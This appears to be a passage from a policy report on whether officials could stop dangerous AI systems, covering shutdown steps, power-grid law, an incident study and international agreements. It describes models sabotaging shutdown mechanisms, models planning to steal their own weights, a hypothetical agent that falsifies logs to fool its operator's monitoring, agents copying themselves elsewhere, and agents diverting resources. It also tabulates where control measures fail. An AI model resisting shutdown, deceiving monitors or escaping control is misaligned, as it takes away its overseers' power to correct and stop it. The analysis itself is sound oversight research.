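Even if everyone obeys a stop order, the AI system may keep running, or another developer may soon build a similar one. The argument's fourth premise is that a stop order would reduce the danger. Whether that is true depends on whether officials can halt the systems they name and on how much safer the country would be afterwards.

### The steps of a stop

A stop order requires someone to detect the danger, decide to act, serve the order on the right people, halt the systems, verify that they have halted, preserve the evidence and eventually permit a restart. Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" obscures most of these steps, and that even the simplest switch can fail. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. The marked stop button required no expertise or permission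 to use, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing it, and he later died.

Detection fails if a system hides its activity or nobody is watching closely. Ordinary drift, in which an agent commits a violation through a series of reasonable-looking steps, is easier to catch. In one study Perez cites, a simple monitor flagged about 95 percent of violations, on average nearly four steps in advance.

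A developer that decides to stop a model loses income. The If Anyone Builds It page *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the website for a book on the dangers of superintelligence, claims that companies whose models planned to steal their own weights found reasons to dismiss each incident. Companies do sometimes act on a warning, as OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 show. But trained people hesitate even when the rule is clear. Pilots are required to abandon every unstable landing approach, but they abandon only about 3 percent. Officials who have not agreed beforehand on when to order a stop will probably hesitate longer.

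A stop order can be hard to serve because the developer, the company using an agent and the company that owns the computers may be separate businesses in different countries. Containing the Conficker worm, which spread across the internet from 2008, depended on voluntary cooperation between security firms and internet registries. Recipients must also check that an order is genuine. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave a stranger administrative control because the stranger had copied its owner's display name.

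**Halt the systems.** Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt a running agent, none of which is sufficient alone.

| Where to intervene | Who usually controls it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Developer | Other software carries out instructions the model has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Company using the agent | The agent finds another tool |
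| Server running the agent's program | That company or a cloud company | The program starts again elsewhere |
| Servers running the model | Developer | The agent's program continues with requests already sent |
| Chips | Chipmaker or regulator | Export controls cover buying chips, not using them |
| Electricity | Utility or data centre | Records are lost, and effects elsewhere remain |

An AI system might also resist. In one set of experiments, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task. The researchers had designed those situations to provoke resistance, which occurred in about 16 percent of cases in a benchmark of more realistic situations. A model's output has no effect until ordinary software carries it out, and people can stop that software by cancelling its passwords or cutting its connections, as long as the model can't reach those controls.

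Inspectors can check whether a data centre is running, but they can't easily tell whether someone has kept a copy of a model's weights. When the Federal Trade Commission ordered companies to delete facial recognition models, it relied on their sworn statements that they had done so.

A stop order should preserve evidence, because a sudden power cut can destroy the records investigators need. A repair can destroy them too. When OpenAI rebuilt a system in July, it erased the agents' messages before the leaders in charge had understood them.

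A stop order should permit a restart, and someone has to decide what the developer must fix first and who will check it. Without clear conditions, a short stop can become indefinite, or the developer can resume with the same fault.

### Why officials could not simply cut the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concluded that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power to a data center to stop a rogue AI. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the rules for the power grid don't provide for disconnecting an industrial site urgently. Those who wrote the rules never imagined that a data center might suddenly endanger people thousands of miles away.

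The federal government's emergency powers over electricity mostly concern keeping it flowing. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration used powers meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from closing old coal plants. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit struck down one such order, for a plant in Michigan. The judges thought the Energy Department's reading of "emergency" had no support in the statute (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). They did not consider whether the department could disconnect a data centre, but the ruling makes new uses of the same power riskier.

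Colgan and colleagues chose a moderate danger because officials facing a threat to civilisation might disregard the legal obstacles. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model from its developer, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data-centre space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer can't shut the agent down because the licence gives it no control over the adapted model or the machines.

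Cutting grid power is the last of six responses that the paper considers:

1. The developer or the firm using the model detects the problem.
2. They or a cloud company disconnect the agent and cancel its credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data-centre operator shuts down the facility.
5. Officials compel network companies to cut its connections.
6. Officials or the utility cut its electricity.

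The early responses are more precise and do less damage, but several could fail at the same time. A capable system could deceive the people watching it, pressure the people who could stop it, and take over the computers they would use to give the order.

The paper identifies five failure modes for a power shutdown, including trouble finding the machines, backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so it can be done at smaller, less visible sites that are harder to find. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connections. Some sites also generate their own electricity. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that dozens of temporary gas turbines power the expansion of Elon Musk's Colossus data centre.

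Colgan and colleagues expect that if the companies involved won't act, the realistic option is to go to court, with grid disconnection as a weak fallback. A court could order the data-centre operator to shut down the facility. This has a practical advantage over ordering the utility to cut the power, because the operator normally controls the backup generators too.

Courts can act quickly against dangerous software. In April 2011 a federal judge in Connecticut let the Justice Department take over the servers controlling Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers, and send those computers a command to stop the malicious program. But investigators already knew where the servers were. An AI agent might copy itself elsewhere while officials were preparing their case, and Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power would then probably not stop it.

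The paper is persuasive about the gap in electricity law, though its example assumes that all the better methods have already failed. At a large developer, cooperating engineers could stop a model much faster than a utility could. The gap matters most when an agent runs on somebody else's machines. The AI Kill Switch Act would also help least in that case, because its orders go to companies that operate AI systems, not to those that only supply computers.

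Perez would let officials give orders to these infrastructure companies too. Each order would name the activity to be stopped, limit the disruption to other customers, give reasons and expire unless renewed. The companies would need a joint plan before the system was deployed, so that nobody had to work out during an emergency who should disconnect what. This addresses the Brown paper's complaint that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

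### How often anyone stops harmful AI

Perez also studied real cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the same 1,400 incidents by what had stopped the system, if anything, and what could have stopped it. Perez settled disagreements by rules fixed in advance and judged the hardest cases personally. Removing incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm left 1,213.

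In 972 of these cases, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. A later apology, repair or lawsuit did not count as a stop. In the other 241 cases, the stop most often came from a private decision, such as withdrawing a product.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Private decision | 76 |
| Order from an agency or the executive | 58 |
| Court order | 41 |
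| Cut-off by a platform or cloud company | 34 |
| Automatic technical stop | 32 |

Public authorities accounted for about two in five stops. This supports the claim that governments can stop AI systems, at least when the harm is visible and they know whom to give the order to.

In 340 of the cases without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the legal authority to act was missing in 506 cases and the technology in 126. Legal authority was the missing element in 92 percent of cases of economic harm and 83 percent of cases of informational harm, such as deepfakes, but in only 20 percent of cases of physical harm. It was the missing element in 14 percent of cases involving agents, which the study defined as systems that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision.

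A government might therefore pass a law allowing it to stop dangerous agents and find that nobody had built the means to do it, though the evidence for this is thin. An agent lacked a possible stop in only 35 of the 1,213 incidents, and in 30 of those the missing element was technical. Twenty-three of those 30 involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents, the kind that attacked Hugging Face. Only two of all the incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped.

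The study has other limits:

- The database records things that went wrong. If engineers quietly stop a system before it does harm, the event may never appear, so the 80 percent figure probably understates how often people stop AI.
- The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 percent of cases, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60 percent.
- Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification in five.
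- Deepfakes and similar content counted as legal gaps by rule. Someone who thinks the main problem is that software can't reliably screen such content would count many of them as technical.

Perez then examined 40 sets of rules on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. Three of these, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, deal with a system already in operation. Vietnam's, the most complete, requires developers and providers to act after a serious incident and lets public authorities order a suspension. None of the 40 fully explains how companies should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve or when the system may resume.

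The count makes governments look somewhat weaker than they are. Several of the 40 are company policies or voluntary standards, which could hardly bind anyone. Perez also left out laws that are not mainly about AI, such as the export law behind the June order against Anthropic that took two models offline within hours.

### Would a rival take over?

A stop averts little of the expected harm if a rival builds the same dangerous system a few months later.

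The time a stop order gains depends on the developer's lead. In a hypothetical example, the leading developer is four months ahead of an equally careless rival. Halting the leader for two months delays the dangerous system by two months, but halting it for a year delays the system by only four months, because the rival builds it first. The delay would be even shorter if the leader's customers and engineers moved to the rival and helped it go faster.

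Four months could still be valuable if people used the time to prepare, but otherwise the stop would only postpone the danger. Software companies could repair flaws that the new model would exploit, and researchers could find out whether its safeguards work. In June, an American official wanted only a few weeks to strengthen national security systems.

Leahy and Alfour describe how a company could get round a ban on new data centres in the United States by using existing ones, building abroad or investing in better algorithms. They cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-2 model may have cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while an equivalent model now costs about $73. The possibility of such workarounds is a strong objection to restricting data centre construction, but a weaker one to an order that forbids a company to develop a specified kind of system anywhere. Such an order still wouldn't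 bind a foreign rival.

### Published weights

Publishing a model's weights is close to irreversible. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove them, but by then anyone could download a copy.

A government could still make a published model harder to use. It could order websites to take down the files and cloud companies to refuse to run them. The order to cloud companies would matter for a model too large to run on ordinary computers. But law-abiding users would be most likely to comply, while criminals and foreign armies could keep their copies and remove the safeguards.

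A stop order does little good after a model's weights are published. That is a reason to test a model more strictly before publication than one that will stay on the developer's computers, where the developer can correct a mistake. Publishing one model's weights also weakens the case for suspending other models with the same dangerous ability.

### Services that depend on the model

Stopping a system can itself cause damage. Engineers shut down a chemical plant in a planned order because an abrupt halt can cause an explosion or a leak. Perez imagines an AI agent that diverts electricity from desalination plants to its own computers. Halting the agent would not immediately restore the water supply, because the plants would need days to restart.

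Officials may also hesitate because the government needs the system. DiGangi (2026), in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*, reports that the Defense Department called one of Musk's data centres critical to national security and revealed that the military had used his company's model Grok to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war.

Perez wants hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI, such as sorting patients by urgency, authorising payments and supplying water. This would cost money even in years when nothing went wrong, but it would make a stop less harmful and officials less afraid to order one.

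### One reckless developer or the whole field

If one developer is unusually careless, the government can reduce the danger without stopping its rivals. When regulators closed the Peach Bottom nuclear plant because operators were sleeping on duty, other plants kept running, but the closure removed the risk from that plant and gave other owners a reason to watch their staff. Similarly, if a developer that hides its models' escapes loses its lead to one that contains its models well, the public is safer even though the technology arrives at about the same time.

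Stopping one developer does not work if the danger comes from the technology itself. If no developer knows how to control the next generation of models, stopping the most careless one only changes which developer loses control first. Officials would have to stop every developer close to building such models, beginning with those in their own country. A common rule would remove domestic rivals' advantage but not foreign rivals'.

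How much a foreign lead matters depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. If it could be controlled, the first country to build it might gain an enormous military advantage, so it would be dangerous for one country to stop while others continued. If it could not be controlled, there is much less to gain from building it first. Leahy and Alfour take the second view, so they think a country should ban superintelligence on its own territory even if others don't. But they oppose a country giving up ordinary data centres while others keep theirs, because these have many military and economic uses. They also accept that a national ban would not protect a country from a superintelligence built abroad.

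For worldwide limits, they propose agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined, so that no country has to stop first and hope others follow. Members would monitor each other and punish violations with measures such as export controls and sanctions. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer had a similar condition, and took effect in 1989 after at least 11 members accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. By contrast, the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force, because it requires ratification by 44 named countries and several have refused.

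An AI agreement might need fewer members at first, because few countries have developers near the frontier. But each of those countries would be hard to replace, so a single refusal could block the agreement. Members would also have to detect secret training, even as training comes to need fewer chips. A joint pause of a few weeks would be easier to agree on than a permanent ban, because a country would lose less if another cheated. It could also let inspectors test their methods before anyone had to rely on them for longer.
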